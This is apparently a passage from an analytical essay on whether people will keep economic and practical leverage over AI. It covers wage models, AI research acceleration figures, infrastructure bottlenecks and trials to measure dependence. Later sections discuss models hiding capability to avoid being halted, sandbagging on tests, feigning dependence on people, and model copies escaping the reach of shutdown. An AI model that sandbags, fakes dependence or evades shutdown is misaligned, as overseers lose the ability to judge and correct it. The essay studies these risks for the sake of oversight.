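The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues from comparative advantage that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Restrepo agrees that scarcity keeps wages above zero, but does not agree that AI would leave whole categories of essential work to people. If machines in the example did only planning, output would stay at 100 no matter how much computing power the economy added. Moving some of that computing power to repairs doubles output.

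Smith allows for an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power, because it could then be profitable to starve people in order to make more AI. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025) develops a similar worry about land and energy, using a standard formula in which wages fall as labor becomes more plentiful relative to everything else. For illustration, suppose output is proportional to labor to the power 0.6 times capital to the power 0.3, with land fixed. If AI multiplies the supply of labor by 100, wages fall to 16 percent of their old level. If factories, roads and other capital also grow a hundredfold, wages fall only to 63 percent, because land is still scarce. Technology would then have to make the economy 58 percent more productive to bring wages back to their old level.

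Barnett thinks technology could easily keep wages from falling for many years as more AI workers are added. But productivity growth of even 1 percent a year, kept up for 30,000 years, would multiply output per worker by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must therefore slow at some point, and after that more AI means lower wages. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below the cost of food, because people would die and labor would become scarce. With AI workers, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI.

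Restrepo concedes that the argument about an AGI-free zone fails if people have to compete with AI for land or energy, but expects AI to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, Restrepo argues, wages and land rents together would still rise, and people own the land. This is reassuring only if people can keep the land, since they would otherwise lose the rents.

AI might also continue to depend on people for new tasks. Automation has destroyed many jobs over two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment, partly because people moved to work that had not existed before. But Barnett argues that a technology able to replace people at any task could do the new ones too. New work would therefore preserve people's leverage only if they learned it faster than AI did. They may do so for some years, particularly in work that comes from supervising AI.

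Demand for human service looks more durable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Restrepo is doubtful, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Some people would surely keep paying for human therapists, waiters and musicians. But because the customers are other people, a strike by therapists would hurt their patients and hardly affect an AI population. This kind of demand could therefore keep people employed without giving them any leverage over AI.

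### What AI developers still need people for

AI developers have tried harder to automate AI research than any other work, and they have begun to publish measurements. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. It concluded that people remained involved, although AI had automated some parts.

AI generates 75 percent of new code across Google, up from 25 percent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. People then review that code, and AI can write most of it while still depending on people for direction.

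The amount of human involvement can overstate how much AI depends on people. People may have reviewed many changes that would have turned out nearly as well without their review, so losing those reviewers might make little difference.

OpenAI's figures come closer, because they count tasks that agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

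| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents kept improving at this rate on the shorter tasks, they would need no help with them by early 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A straight-line projection is probably too simple, though, because success varied so much by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing the code that runs finished models. People at OpenAI still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

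Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for these agents. A company would hardly spend that much on one person's agents unless it thought the person's direction made them more useful.

The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up research. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

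A researcher who gets twice as much done with AI may be just as hard to replace as before, or harder, so a doubling of pace doesn't show that people matter less. Research that continued without the researcher would show a loss of leverage, but AI agents did poorly on the best direct test of this. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result is based on a single technique, but it measures independence more directly than a count of code changes does.

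### Chips, power and construction

AI needs physical infrastructure as well as software, and people still operate chip factories, build and wire data centers, and keep power stations working. Restrepo lists energy and infrastructure among the likely bottlenecks, and this kind of capital grows slowly. Barnett contrasts the world's computing power, which doubles every few years, with the American railroad network, which would take enormous planning and a long permitting process to double.

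An AI population is only as independent of people as its least automated essential stage allows. If machines could sustain 90 percent of research, 50 percent of chip production and 10 percent of power generation without people, losing human workers would soon reduce total output to about 10 percent of its previous level, because most chips would have no electricity. Automating more of the research would not change that figure. This is the strongest reason to think AI will still depend on people after it no longer needs human programmers.

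Some workers' strikes would affect an AI much sooner than others. A walkout by power-station staff could affect it within hours or days. If chip-factory staff walked out and a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, the AI would still have 80 percent of its chips after one year and 51 percent after three. Three years might be long enough to automate the factory. People who supply something that AI can stockpile therefore have less leverage than their importance suggests.

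### Whether people can still switch AI off

People can have leverage over an AI system either because it depends on them or because they can impose a loss on it. OpenAI says that people at the company still decide whether to pause a system, so they can impose a loss on it as long as it stops when ordered to.

Before anyone gives the order to stop a model, staff have to notice a problem and agree to act, which could take days. They can stop only models running on computers the company controls, so a copy running elsewhere would be unaffected.

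eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during tests. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will stay where they can shut it off, although these cases don't show that a model could survive a determined attempt to do so.

Keeping the switch working also costs money. Eisenhower had a similar worry about deterrence, which worked but required spending every year. According to eWeek, safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing OpenAI needed during development. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to cut that monitoring, and the public has little say because the companies control the switch.

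### How soon forecasters expect the change

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from METR's study that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a forecast the AI Futures Project published in 2025. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts RSI less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

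Barnett's forecast is more cautious, but it dates from January 2025, before nearly all of this evidence. Barnett guessed that human wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

Both forecasts could be right, because they are about different things. Mowshowitz predicts when AI will be able to improve itself, and such AI could soon supply the know-how that machines lack at the start of the repair example. Barnett predicts when AI will be so plentiful that people can't earn enough to buy food. People's leverage over AI would probably run out between the two dates, after machines could do the essential physical work but possibly long before wages collapsed. Fast progress in research could shorten that interval by speeding up robotics, but people or machines would still have to build the robots.

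### Whether anyone could tell

Even experts with unusual access can't say exactly how much AI R&D has sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the effect on the public. In its published August report, Anthropic said its R&D had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2," while in the private version it said the speed-up might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

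The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but it would decide the outcome under a rule with a fixed threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If people can't tell whether a threshold has been crossed, they can't safely plan to start negotiating when it is.

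AI systems might themselves make it harder to tell how capable they are. In Mohseni's model, even a well-meaning AI has a reason to seem less capable if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Hiding an ability is therefore not a sign of bad intentions, and Mohseni advises people not to base the decision to halt on capability alone. Researchers have gotten language models to underperform deliberately on tests, but this doesn't show that a model would do so on its own initiative to avoid a halt.

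An AI's dependence on people is in some respects harder to fake than its performance on a test. An AI can deliberately give wrong answers, but it can't easily hide who repaired the transformers at a power station last year. It could still ask for help it didn't need, and a count of how often people were involved would not reveal this.

### What to measure

Trials in which people deliberately stopped helping would give the most informative measurement of AI's dependence on them. A developer could let agents run a research program for a month without human direction and compare the results with those of a similar program that people directed. Data centers, chip factories and power stations could run their own trials, starting with small sections where a failure would do little damage. Each trial would measure what fraction of normal output continued, and for how long. The lowest fraction from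 any of these trials would be the best estimate of AI independence.

To know how much they could take away, people would also need to estimate what share of the world's AI computing they could switch off, how long they would take to notice a problem and agree to act, and how soon the AI could restore what it had lost. They would have to measure the damage as a fraction of everything AI produces, since a fixed amount of damage matters less as AI grows.

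Suppose the trials showed that AI depended on people for 60 percent of its output one year and 45 percent the next, and that people could destroy another 5 percent. If people needed 20 percent of all resources to stay as well off as before AI, and dependence kept falling by 15 percentage points a year, the threshold in Mohseni's model would be two years away. The bargain people actually got could leave them worse off sooner if AI became a stronger negotiator.

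A trend line like this would miss a sudden discovery. Anyone estimating when people will lose their leverage should also keep a list of the essential tasks that machines can't yet do at any price. In the repair example, the list had one item, and trials would have shown complete dependence until the day before the engineers found their method.
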